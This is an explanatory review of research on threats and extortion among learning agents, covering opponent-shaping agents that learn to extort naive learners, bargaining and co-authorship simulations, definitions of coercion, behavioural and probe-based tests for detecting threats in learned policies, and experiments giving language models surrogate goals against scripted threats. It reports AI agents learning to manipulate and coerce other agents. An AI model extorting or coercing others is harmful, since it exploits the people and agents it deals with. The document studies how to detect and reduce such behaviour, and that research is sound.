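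The researchers tested their account on LOLA by changing how many of the opponent's learning steps it predicts. With few steps, the predicted opponent stays close to the actual one, which is another extorter, and the two LOLA agents cooperated. With many steps, the predicted opponent turns into a naive learner that is easy to exploit, and both agents got low payoffs because each was trying to extort the other. Their behavior looked like simple defection, but one of the policies trained with 20 steps extorted a new naive learner when the researchers paired them.

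It therefore matters whether an agent's idea of its opponent is accurate. An agent that expects a naive learner will try to extort it, and if that expectation is wrong, both sides may lose. An agent that has met both kinds of opponent can learn to treat them differently. The second half of the paper shows this with more realistic agents.

### Larger agents and longer memories

In the experiments so far on learning-aware agents, the researchers calculated each policy's payoff exactly. They next used a recurrent neural network, which reads a long record of play and has to learn from samples. The naive opponent used the same network but saw only the current game. The learning-aware agent was not told which kind of opponent it was playing, but it saw many games in a row, so it could observe how its opponent changed between them.

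The training rule mattered. The naive opponent updates its policy after a batch of B games played in parallel. An action in one game contributes only about 1/B of that update, but the update affects all B games that follow. The M-FOS rule weights rewards from the current game B times too heavily relative to rewards from later games, so in a large batch the value of influencing the opponent nearly disappears. The new method, COALA-PG, corrects this weighting.

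Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive opponents learned to extort them. They first encouraged the opponent to cooperate and then exploited it towards the end of the sequence. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule against the same opponents defected from the beginning and earned less. In mixed groups, the COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, while with the M-FOS rule the whole group ended up defecting. So an agent with an incentive to extort and a long enough memory can still fail to learn extortion because its training rule gives too little weight to the opponent's future behaviour.

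The researchers also used CleanUp-lite, in which two agents gather apples beside a river. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, but an agent that cleans has less time to harvest. An agent can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes it for five steps. CleanUp-lite is closer to Clifton's threat game than the Prisoner's Dilemma is, because harming the other agent is a separate action that uses up a turn.

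The COALA-PG agents taught naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples. The bargain is unfair but leaves both sides better off, as zero-determinant extortion does compared with mutual defection. The reported zapping rates are averages, so they don't show whether a COALA-PG agent zapped its partner for failing to clean. The agents may have learned to punish free-riding or found some other way to influence their partners.

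### Opponent shaping with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended this research to language model agents, which makes "discovery" harder to establish. An M-FOS agent starts with random weights, so if it ends up extorting its opponents, it must have learned to do so in training. A language model has already been trained on text about blackmail, tit for tat and hostage-taking. To show that it discovered extortion through play, an experimenter would have to compare its behaviour before and after training on the game, and preferably check that it doesn't simply recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

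In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, language models learned to give in to punishment but not to punish, so language models may not learn extorting and giving in equally easily. The rival in training followed a fixed rule, so the models could not profit by changing what another agent learned. In the work on M-FOS and COALA-PG, agents learned to extort by playing against opponents that could learn.

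### An agent that learned to refuse

Two studies of bargaining come closer to threats as most people understand them, because an agent can make a demand or refuse one to its own disadvantage. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020), two neural networks negotiated over three issues that they valued differently. One learned to make offers and the other learned when to accept them. If they reached no agreement in 20 rounds, each got −1 in a "conflict deal".

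At first the offering network did better, because the accepting network accepted almost any offer. Around the 1,600th round of training, the accepting network began to refuse offers until the deadline, and both networks' rewards fell to −1. The offering network then began making fairer offers. Chang describes the refusal as a non-credible threat and compares it to evolutionary models in which populations come to reject low offers once reputations are known.

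Chang built the deadline and the penalty into the game, but the networks discovered the refusal and the concession that followed, with both sides learning throughout. Unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing hurt the agent that did it, because any positive offer was worth more than the −1 it got at the deadline.

But the accepting network may not have learned a threat. Its only inputs were the current offer and the time, and it was trained on its own reward, so it had no obvious way to learn that refusing now would bring better offers later in training. The refusals may have begun as a mistake. When Chang trained agents against opponents that made steadily better offers, the agents learned to wait, then waited too long and hit the deadline. The accepting network might have made the same error, and the offering network would still have had to raise its offers. To distinguish these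 explanations, one could test the trained network with a low offer in the last round before the deadline and, in a separate game, a fair offer in the same round. A network that had learned to punish unfairness would refuse only the low offer.

Whatever its origin, the refusal worked against the stronger party and led to a more equal division, so it is a better example of resistance than of extortion.

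### Agents that kept threatening and stopped carrying it out

*Friends, Foes, and First Authors* (Bengal and Lazebnik, 2026) simulates 10,000 researchers who write papers together over about 30 years. At any point before a paper is finished, an author can demand a better position in the author list and threaten to block publication. If all the co-authors accept, the author moves up. If any of them refuses, the author must either withdraw the demand, which slightly damages friendships with them, or insist, which destroys the paper.

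Some of the simulated researchers, called greedy, followed a fixed rule that considered only the current paper. The others used a neural network, trained to maximise rewards over a whole career, to decide whether to issue an ultimatum, whether to agree to someone else's, and whether to insist after a refusal. These trained agents were learning as both threateners and targets. A fixed rule set the position they demanded.

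The table compares a population in which everyone follows the greedy rule with one in which everyone uses the trained network. The figures are averages per paper.

| | All greedy | All trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatums issued | 0.937 | 1.019 |
| Ultimatums accepted | 0.427 | 0.325 |
| Ultimatums withdrawn | 0.391 | 0.694 |
| Papers destroyed | 0.120 | 0.000 |

The trained agents issued ultimatums about as often as the greedy ones but never carried out the threat. Across all the mixed populations, they issued more than a million ultimatums and destroyed no papers, while roughly one in eight of the greedy agents' ultimatums ended with a destroyed paper. The trained agents also gave in less often when targeted, voting for 51 to 60 per cent of the demands put to them, compared with 67 to 73 per cent for the greedy agents.

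Learning therefore affected whether agents carried out threats much more than whether they made them, so a study that counted only ultimatums would have found almost no effect.

Bengal and Lazebnik attribute the change to reputation and the value of future collaborations. Insisting does cut an agent's ties with its coauthors on the paper and damage its other friendships. But the training reward also included a separate penalty, proportional to the work the agent had put in, for destroying a paper by insisting. The agents might have learned to withdraw because of this penalty alone. Retraining them without it would show how much the loss of reputation contributes.

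About a third of ultimatums still succeeded, which is also puzzling. When everyone uses the trained network, nobody ever insists, so a target has nothing to fear from refusing. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a threatener that backs down once loses its credibility for the rest of the game, and these agents backed down hundreds of thousands of times.

The simulation's design suggests a reason. Each agent's network receives a record of the ultimatums that agent has issued, refused or withdrawn, but no such record for its co-authors. A target therefore can't tell whether the author making a demand has always backed down before. The agents also learned in a population where, even late in training, about a fifth of the authors were greedy and sometimes did insist. Bengal and Lazebnik then fixed the network before running the comparison, so the targets couldn't learn that the threats had become empty.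 If the targets could remember who had bluffed, or could keep learning, the trained agents might have to stop issuing ultimatums or start carrying some of them out.

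## How can a threat be identified in a learned policy?

Bengal and Lazebnik could count threats because their simulation had separate moves for issuing an ultimatum and insisting on it. In most environments, an observer sees only agents that move, take things and sometimes harm each other. The observer has to decide whether the harm is part of a threat, which requires a definition that applies to behaviour, and the available definitions conflict.

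### Three definitions and four cases

Four invented cases show how a threat differs from a warning, a trade offer and a punishment for cheating. In each, someone tells the owner of an online shop to pay $100. The first speaker threatens to attack the shop's server unless the owner pays. The second warns that the server room will flood in the next storm unless the owner buys a pump. The third, an engineer, offers to speed up the server for $100 and will otherwise leave it alone. The fourth speaks for a firm that shares its server with the shop. The owner has broken their agreement by not paying the shop's share, and the firm will punish this by cutting off the shop's access until the owner pays.

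Kiener's *Coercion* traces most modern discussion of coercion to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On this approach, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off than the baseline. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral baseline, which is what morality requires.

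The two baselines usually agree. Servers aren't normally attacked, and nobody has a right to attack them, so on either baseline the first speaker makes a threat and the engineer makes an offer. The speaker who warns of a flood doesn't propose to do anything. Nozick also required that a threatener choose the harm partly because it makes refusal less attractive. This requirement separates threats from warnings even when the speaker would help cause the harm.

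In Nozick's best-known example, the baselines give different answers. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does, and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat. But the same rule gives an odd answer about the cheat. If firms usually overlook unpaid shares, the shop's owner prefers that to what morality requires, so being cut off counts as a threat.

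The statistical baseline is especially awkward for learned agents. If an agent has attacked its target since the first round of training, attacks are the normal course of events, and holding back after a payment looks like an offer. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives another objection, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which removes the contribution of the person making the proposal. On this baseline the merchant is making an offer, because without the merchant the customers would have no goods to buy at any price, while the slave owner is making a threat, because without the owner nobody would beat the slave.

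Philosophers also disagree about whether a threat has to be wrong to count as coercion. Kiener contrasts a robber who threatens to shoot with a police officer who threatens to shoot someone unless they drop a gun. On moralised views only the robber coerces, while on non-moralised views both do. Non-moralised views suit experiments better, because an experimenter can measure harm and compliance but would have to make the moral judgement separately.

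In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) define extortion without a baseline. They assume that players bind themselves in a fixed order and that an earlier player can make its action depend on what later players do. An extortion is a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is the best available given those already made. One of their games has these payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

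| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Suppose the column player first commits to playing left if the row player chooses bottom and right if the row player chooses top. The row player now gets 0 from top or 1 from bottom, so it chooses bottom and the column player gets 3. Harrenstein and colleagues describe such a commitment as one promise combined with one or more threats. The promise is to answer bottom with left, and the column player keeps it. The threat is to answer top with right, which would lower the column player's payoff by 2, but the column player never has to do this because the row player chooses bottom.

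This definition captures the structure of a threat, including the threatened action that is never carried out, but it also covers much that isn't ordinarily called extortion. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that every finite game has at least one such extortion for every order of the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player's best commitment is to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect otherwise, which leaves both better off than mutual defection. An engineer who commits to work only if paid also counts as an extorter, as does a target in Clifton's threat game who commits first to refusing every threat. The definition therefore identifies whoever gains from committing first, which in the threat game may be either side.

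Paul Christiano suggested a third approach in the discussion of his essay on implicit extortion, based on how people fare when others expect them to pay. Someone expected to pay extortionists receives more threats and ends up worse off, while someone expected to pay trading partners receives more offers and ends up better off. A warning about a flood is neither a threat nor an offer, because the flood doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

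Enforcing a contract against a cheat is closer to trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts Hobbes's argument that nobody can safely go first in an agreement unless some power can punish the other party for breaking it. A shop owner who is known to pay when a partner enforces a contract will find more partners. However, someone who never wants another contract might do better being known to ignore enforcement.

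Christiano accepted that the boundary is blurry. A commenter asked about a barista who takes slightly less care over the coffee of customers who don't tip every day. The answer again depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the coffee is worse than it would be if there were no tipping, the customer loses by being known to respond to this treatment. If tips bring extra care, the customer gains.

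| Case | Nozick's baselines | Best commitment | Expected to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to attack | Threat | Extortion | Worse off |
| Flood warning | Not a threat | No commitment involved | No effect |
| Engineer's offer | Offer | Extortion, if the engineer commits first | Better off |
| Cutting off a cheat | Depends on how firms usually treat cheats | Extortion, if the firm commits first | Usually better off |

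For a learned policy, the most useful parts of these definitions are the two that an experimenter can check. The first is the conditional plan, which makes the policy a threat if harm follows refusal but not compliance. The second is the subtraction baseline, by which the threat is also extortion if a target that complies does worse than it would without the threatener.

"Harm" here has to mean any loss to the target, whatever causes it, because a researcher who looked only for attacks would miss threats that work through rewards. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the extorter only pays rewards. Suppose a shop earns $1,000 a week if its rival keeps prices up and $400 if the rival cuts them. The rival earns $500 by keeping prices up and $450 by cutting them. An outsider demands $500 from the shop and commits to pay the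 rival $100 for cutting prices if the shop refuses. With that payment, the rival would earn more by cutting prices, so refusing would leave the shop with $400. The shop therefore pays the outsider and keeps $500.

### Why ordinary play says little

Harrenstein and colleagues note that a threat works by deterrence, so the threatener doesn't carry it out when it succeeds. Ordinary play therefore provides less evidence of a threat the more reliably the threat works.

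A hypothetical agent attacks its target after 90 per cent of refusals and 5 per cent of compliances. In 1,000 rounds, the target refuses 10 times and complies 990 times, so the agent attacks about 9 times after a refusal and about 50 times after compliance. Someone who counted the attacks would find that more than five in six followed compliance, and might conclude that the agent attacks at random. An agent that ignored the target's choice and attacked in 5.9 per cent of rounds would produce about the same total.

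The counts mislead because compliance is 99 times as common as refusal, so the researcher has to compare rates. Here the target suffered after 9 of 10 refusals and after about 50 of 990 instances of compliance. Ten refusals are enough here, since a 95 per cent confidence interval for 9 out of 10 runs from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. If the target had refused only twice and suffered both times, the interval would begin at about 16 per cent. If it had never refused, the researcher could not calculate a rate for refusal.

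Real cases would be harder, because nobody announces an implicit threat, so the observer has to guess the demand. It might be to hand over coins, stay out of a corner of the grid or keep a river clean. An observer who tested 100 possible demands, none of them connected to the harm, would still find about five significant, on average, at the usual 5 per cent level.

Punishment can also come late, as in Littman and Stone's Godfather strategy. Looking several rounds ahead would catch delayed punishment, but also unrelated harm. An agent that does harm at random in 5 per cent of rounds has a 23 per cent chance of doing so at least once in any five rounds.

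Even a large difference in rates doesn't show that refusal causes the harm. A target might refuse mainly when food is scarce, and the other agent might attack mainly when food is scarce. Refusals and attacks would then be correlated even if the other agent ignored the target's choice.

### Four tests

Unlike people who study human extortion, experimenters can copy a trained agent, control its opponent and rerun the same situation. The following tests are inferences from the definitions above, not an established procedure. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts of coercion that focus on how the target's situation changes from accounts that focus on the coercer. A researcher needs evidence about both, because very different policies can cause the same loss to a target.

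The most direct test is to force refusals. The experimenter stops the agent's training, takes control of the target in randomly chosen rounds, and makes it refuse in half of them and comply in the rest. With 200 rounds of each, the invented agent would do harm about 180 times after refusals and 10 times after compliance. Because chance determines when the target refuses, scarce food can't explain the difference.

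The experimenter should also force longer runs of refusals, because an agent that remembers 500 payments might treat one refusal as a mistake and punish only the third in a row. The test can show that harm depends on refusal, but not why. It would give the same result for an extorter, an agent that punishes cheats and one that just reacts aggressively to refusal.

The experimenter can also check whether doing harm lowers the agent's immediate reward by rerunning the same moment twice, once with the harmful action and once with it blocked. In Clifton's threat game, the difference in reward is 2. If harm raises the immediate reward, as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent may simply be seeking that reward rather than carrying out a threat. The comparison has to leave out later concessions, because carrying out a threat may build a reputation that increases the agent's reward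 in the long run.

A threat doesn't strictly require that the threatener lose by carrying it out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that following through usually lowers the threatener's utility, or at least doesn't raise it, but a robber may threaten to take by force what the victim won't hand over, and gain by doing so. Testing for a loss would miss that robber. It also wouldn't rule out spite, since a spiteful agent accepts losses to hurt others.

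To test whether the agent does harm in order to win concessions, the experimenter can continue its training against a target that refuses in, say, half of all rounds, whatever has happened to it. With Clifton's payoffs, carrying out a threat would then lower the agent's payoff by 2 each time and never win a concession, so an agent that had learned to carry out threats for the concessions should gradually stop. The target must sometimes refuse, because otherwise the agent would never have to choose whether to carry out a threat.

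A second copy of the agent should continue training against a target that does learn. If harm fades only against the unresponsive target, the target's responses probably sustained it. If it fades in both copies, the agent may have been doing harm that lowered its own reward for no good reason, and would have unlearned it anyway. If harm persists against the unresponsive target, the agent may have an intrinsic preference for harming others, or it may explore too little to discover that it could hold back. An agent with a long memory might also recognise that this target doesn't react, and spare it while remaining ready to punish others.

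In the remaining test, the experimenter removes the threatener and measures the target's average reward when it acts alone. The experimenter then compares this baseline with the target's reward when it complies. In Christiano's example, the target would lose nothing if the threatener were absent but loses $100 by paying, so this is extortion.

Removing the other agent gives a clear answer only if the target can manage without it. In CleanUp-lite, where two agents share the work of cleaning a river, a target left alone would have no help with the cleaning. Suppose a partner's work is worth 500 to the target and the partner uses threats to extract 100. The target is still 400 better off than it would be alone, so the removal test would not detect the extortion. Keeping the partner but disabling its harmful action would reveal it. This second test can also fail, as in Zimmerman's case, mentioned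 by Kiener, of someone who offers another person a badly paid job while preventing them from finding work elsewhere. Disabling only the employer's ability to withdraw the offer would leave the obstruction in place, whereas removing the employer would remove both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma can't be played without a second player, so the experimenter has to choose some other baseline against which to compare a player's payoff. A player that complies with zero-determinant extortion does better than under mutual defection but worse than under mutual cooperation, so whether the strategy counts as extortion in the ordinary sense depends on the baseline.

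### Other reasons for doing harm

Several other kinds of agent do harm that lowers their own payoff. The table gives the results each should produce if it has no other motive. These are predictions from the definitions, not experimental findings.

| Reason for harm | More harm after forced refusals? | Immediate cost to the agent? | Fades against an unresponsive target? | Complying target worse off than without the agent? |
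|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| General spite | No | Often | No | Yes |
| Self-defence | Only if refusing endangers the agent | No, if it prevents a larger loss | No, if the danger continues | No |
| Norm enforcement | Yes, if refusing breaks the norm | Often | Yes, if learned as a deterrent | Usually not |
| Exploration noise | No | Often | No, if exploration stays fixed | Slightly |

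Spite is easy to distinguish from extortion if the agent harms everyone equally. Vengefulness, which Taylor lists separately, is harder to distinguish because a vengeful agent might treat a refusal as a wrong and harm only those who refuse. It would then look like an extorter until it was trained against a target that never responds to threats and kept harming that target despite gaining nothing. Even this result would be unclear if the agent had first learned to value revenge because revenge brought concessions.

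Self-defence can be mistaken for a threat when the target's refusal endangers the other agent. If a target refuses to leave a narrow passage, an agent coming through may push it aside to avoid a collision. Blocking the push and observing what happens to the agent would show whether the push prevents a loss.

Norm enforcement is the behavior that most closely resembles extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either extortionate or generous opponents. People punished the extorters by refusing to cooperate fully, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the extorters' even more. A researcher who checked only whether harm was conditional and costly to the person inflicting it would have classified these victims as threateners.

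*Factors of extortion scenarios* defines retaliation as an action that hurts both players and follows another's uncooperative or harmful act. What counts as uncooperative again depends on the choice of default. The essay gives the example of a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. If a selfish person would walk past by default, the law is technically extortion, although most people benefit from it. Removing the agent that punishes would show whether a target who complies gains from the arrangement, but not whether the underlying norm was fair.

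Exploration noise is simpler to deal with. If an agent chooses at random between harming and holding back in 10 per cent of rounds, this will produce harm in 5 per cent of all rounds, which would account for all the harm that the invented agent does after compliance. The experimenter can switch this randomness off before testing. But if the policy itself assigns a 5 per cent probability to harm, the experimenter cannot remove it this way, and only the difference between the two rates matters.

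### When training never shaped the response

Forcing the target to refuse tests the threatener's off-path behaviour. If the target learned early to comply, the threatener has had almost no practice with refusals, so training may have had very little influence on how it responds to them. A neural network still produces an action, because the same parameters determine what it does in every situation, but that action could be left over from its random initialization or be a side effect of what it learned in other situations.

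How much it matters why an agent does harm after a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to know whether it would do such harm, and the reason makes little difference to the victim. But to study whether agents learn to make threats, a researcher needs evidence that training favoured the harm because it brought concessions.

Saved copies from earlier in training could help answer the second question. If the target refused often at first, and the agent became more likely to punish refusals during that time, the punishment probably has something to do with the target's later compliance. If the agent was already harming targets that refused before it had any training, it probably doesn't. Repeating the experiment from different random starting points would also help. If all ten agents out of ten punish refusals, this is unlikely to be an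 accident, but it might be if only five do.

Forcing refusals throughout training would also give the agent regular practice in responding to them, but it would change what the agent learns. In the three-step game, carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 2 and brings no gain in that round. Regular refusals would therefore teach a short-sighted threatener to back down, which would remove the threat the experimenter was trying to measure.

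### Recognising extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers have developed a method for recognising extortion from a record of play, without access to the strategy behind it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, start from the fact that zero-determinant extortion requires an exact relation between four probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that a player cooperates after both cooperated, p₂ after only that player did, p₃ after only the opponent did, and p₄ after neither did. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a strategy is extortionate if

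p₄ = 0, p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3, and p₂ + p₃ < 1.

A strategy that Knight and colleagues call Extort-2 cooperates with probabilities 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 in the four situations. These probabilities satisfy all three conditions, and the strategy enforces a surplus twice its opponent's. But a record of play gives only estimates of the probabilities, and these will almost never satisfy the conditions exactly. In one 20-round match against an opponent that alternated between cooperating and defecting, Extort-2 cooperated 2 times out of 2, 1 out of 5, 3 out of 8 and 0 out of 4 in the four situations. Judged by these frequencies, it doesn't meet the exact definition of an extorter.

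Knight and colleagues therefore measure how far the estimates are from the nearest strategy that fits. They subtract 1 from p₁ and p₂ to get the vector

p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄),

and look for numbers α and β that bring the vector

(2α + 2β, −α + 4β, 4α − β, 0)

as close to p̃ as possible. The error measure, SSE, is the sum of the squared differences that remain. The ratio −β/α estimates χ, the multiple that the player is trying to enforce. A small SSE together with a χ above 1 is grounds for suspicion, although the investigator has to decide how small is small enough. For the 20-round match, the calculation gives an SSE of about 0.04 and a χ of about 1.94, close to the true values of 0 and 2.

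Identifying extortion requires both SSE and χ. A player that always defects has an SSE of only 0.059, but its χ is about −2.9, so it isn't enforcing an extortionate relation. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, has a χ of 16 but an SSE of 1.235.

The team tested the method on two tournaments, one with 19 strategies and one with 204. They ran the smaller tournament 60 times, with 2,000 rounds per match. In the larger one, the method gave the known extorters a mean SSE of about 0.02 and recovered their multiples almost exactly. The published version of the work (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports measured values of 1.998, 3.002 and 4.000 for strategies designed to enforce 2, 3 and 4.

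A learned policy may look harmless against one opponent and extortionate against another, so an investigator has to test it against several. In the larger tournament, the highest-scoring strategies, which earlier researchers had trained to maximise their scores, cooperated with one another but behaved extortionately towards some weaker opponents. They won less than a quarter of their matches. Extort-2, by contrast, won 85 per cent of its matches but came 200th out of 204 by score, because it spent about 65 per cent of its time in mutual defection.

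The method depends on the opponent giving the player enough opportunities to reveal its strategy. An opponent that always cooperates never produces the two outcomes in which it defects, so the record doesn't show how the player responds to them. Knight and colleagues fill each gap with the player's overall rate of cooperation. Against such an opponent, Extort-2 cooperates 75 per cent of the time, and filling both gaps with that rate raises the SSE to about 0.58 and lowers the estimated multiple to 1.2. An extorter therefore looks least like one when its victim always cooperates. Knight and colleagues suggest measuring strategies in a noisy environment, where some moves go wrong, which would serve much the same purpose as forcing refusals.

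The number of rounds needed also varies. In the 2024 examples, about ten rounds were enough to see that the top-scoring strategy was not zero-determinant, but recognising some other strategies took much longer.

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* classified 13 of the 29 more powerful players in one treatment as extortionate, based on their play. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the others, and their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1. By definition, the extorters cooperated less than their partners did. Before calling their behaviour a threat, a researcher would also need to know how the powerful players reacted to less cooperative partners.

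### Reading messages and internal states

If agents can communicate, their messages may reveal the demand, the condition and the harm, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess. For example, an agent may announce that it will harm the target unless the target hands over a coin. An experimenter can then make the target refuse to hand over a coin, without testing 100 possible demands. However, a message is better evidence that an agent makes threats than that it would carry them out. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, people who had made a threat punished fewer than half of the grabs that followed, and Bengal and Lazebnik's trained agents never carried out their threats.

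When agents invent their own signals during training, nobody knows what the signals mean. An experimenter could replace one signal with another to see whether the target complies more often, then force the target to refuse after each signal to see whether the sender harms it. A signal works as a threat, whatever its form, if it increases compliance and the sender harms the target after a refusal.

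An agent's internal states might help show why it does harm, which is the hardest thing to tell from its behaviour. Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings depended on the speaker's reason, and so does the difference between deterrence and revenge. Some agents plan by predicting what will happen after each possible action. If such an agent predicts that harming the target will lead to payments, and stops choosing harm when the experimenter edits that prediction, it was probably doing harm to obtain the payments. Many agents also estimate how much future reward to expect in each situation. A higher estimate after punishing a refusal than after letting it pass would also suggest this motive, but if the target rarely refuses, training will have done little to correct the estimate or to shape the agent's behaviour after a refusal.

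Most agents don't keep their predictions in a form that people can read, so researchers train probes, small programs that look for a particular kind of information in a network's internal activity. A probe for threats would need examples already labelled as threats, and forced refusals are one way to get them. If the examples didn't distinguish extortion from norm enforcement, the probe probably wouldn't either. In a 2024 agenda, Taylor listed probes among the possible methods but planned to rely mostly on behavioural tests in the near term, because evaluations based on internal states were still at an early stage.

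## What have threat experiments with language-model agents found?

Language models' training text already includes threats, so a researcher can test a model by writing a threat and recording the response. But a model that gives in may be imitating stories about kidnappers and blackmailers rather than applying what it has learned from the consequences of refusing.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested models as targets in this way to find out whether a model could adopt a surrogate goal. They knew of no earlier experiments on the subject.

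### How a surrogate goal changes the threat game

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later. Suppose Alice can threaten Bob's business with a $100 advertising campaign. Bob could tell his AI agent to object as strongly to her burning $100 as to the campaign. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses her demand and she carries out the threat, the business is unharmed.

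Clifton's 2020 agenda adds this option to the payoff table of the original threat game. The first payoff in each cell is for the principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for.

| | Threatens the real goal | Threatens the surrogate goal | Makes no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

When the agent refuses a surrogate threat, its principal loses nothing, but the agent has to choose as if the loss were 10. If the agent gives in to half of all threats of either kind, the threatener gains only 0.05 by switching to surrogate threats, but the principal's average loss falls from 7.5 to 2.5.

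DiGiovanni's condition of concession equivalence matters because an agent might refuse every surrogate threat if it took into account that burning money hurts nobody. The threatener would then go back to threatening the real goal.

Giving in too often to surrogate threats causes a different problem, because it encourages threats that nobody would otherwise make. Suppose the agent gives in to only 20 per cent of threats against the real goal. The threatener loses 0.6 on average from each of these threats, so it has no reason to make them. But if the agent gave in to half of surrogate threats, the threatener would gain an average of 1.55 from each one and the principal would lose 2.5.

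Oesterheld and colleagues see two advantages of surrogate goals over other ways of dealing with threats. Unlike a commitment to refuse every threat, a surrogate goal doesn't make the threatener worse off. It also doesn't require anyone to judge the strength of the threatener's position, whereas a principal who offered a fixed payment to be left alone would have to estimate how much the threatener could otherwise extract.

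The researchers also considered making the agent less likely to give in to threats against the real goal, which would give threateners a clearer reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. But some threateners might overlook the surrogate goal, and the agent would then respond differently to ordinary threats for no benefit. The researchers therefore tried to make the agent respond the same way to both kinds of threat, which they expected to be harder.

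### The scripted threats

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, ScamCo, a fraudulent company, wants a restaurant owner named David to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers wanted a model to treat the surrogate threat like the ordinary one and continue to ignore the pointless one.

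"Burning money" here means setting fire to banknotes. Some models took it as a figure of speech for wasting money, so they also gave in to some pointless threats until the researchers clarified the prompt.

The burned money stands for the harm the threatener could have done at the same cost. In an example that the researchers gave GPT-4 as a template, an airline wants an airport to lower its landing fees by $30,000. Cancelling a route would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. If the airline instead threatens to burn $100,000, the airport's agent has to respond as if $6.5 million were at stake. To do this, it must know what else the airline could have done with the money. The scenario's background includes this information, but a real agent might have to guess.

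The researchers adjusted the prompt to get a mixture of responses, so how often the models gave in is little evidence of how they normally respond to threats. In early tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The final prompt therefore told the models to maximise expected utility, always give in to highly effective threats, and never give in to silly or non-credible ones.

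Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models gave in to pointless threats because of the text they were trained on. If someone in a text demands $100 and threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves otherwise, the other person probably has some reason to care about the loaves, so a model trained to predict text might reasonably predict that the person will pay. If so, knowledge from pretraining alone produced these concessions.

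### Four methods

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like one spending $1,000 to harm the user. The prompt gave examples of texts with and without surrogate threats, but no complete answers. The right answer depends on how the model would respond to an ordinary threat. If it gives in to an ordinary threat a quarter of the time, it should give in to the matching surrogate threat a quarter of the time, which a single example can't show.

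Another method divides the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decides whether a text contains someone threatening to burn their own money. If so, the model rewrites the text to contain an ordinary threat instead. In one example, an author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher spends another $300,000 on promotion. In the rewritten version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, at the same cost. In the last step, the model responds to the rewritten text without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

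If the model detects and rewrites the threat correctly, this method guarantees that it responds to both kinds of threat the same way. In a single conversation, the model might give in less often because it knew that the user would come to no real harm. The researchers also tried a version of the three-step method in which they trained a model specifically to do the rewriting.

The remaining method was fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of the desired answers. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to answer surrogate threats with responses that a model had given to ordinary ones. For example, the answer paired with a threat to burn banknotes might discuss damaging rumours. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept the other 32 for testing. Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well, and GPT-3.5's own responses made better training examples than those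 from the more powerful GPT-4.

This fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. The tests also included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, so the results come from models that are now several generations old.

### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, the researchers collected 20 answers from the original model to the ordinary threat and 20 from the modified model to the surrogate threat. They then compared how often the two gave in. Squaring the difference between the two shares would exaggerate it, because the shares also differ by chance. If both models really gave in half the time, the squared difference would average 0.025, which looks like a real gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the part due to chance:

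(x̄ − ȳ)² − s²ₓ/20 − s²ᵧ/20,

where x̄ and ȳ are the two shares and s² is the variance within each set of answers. This estimate is correct on average, but it can fall below zero. Two shares of exactly one half give about −0.026. The researchers averaged the estimates over all the scenarios.

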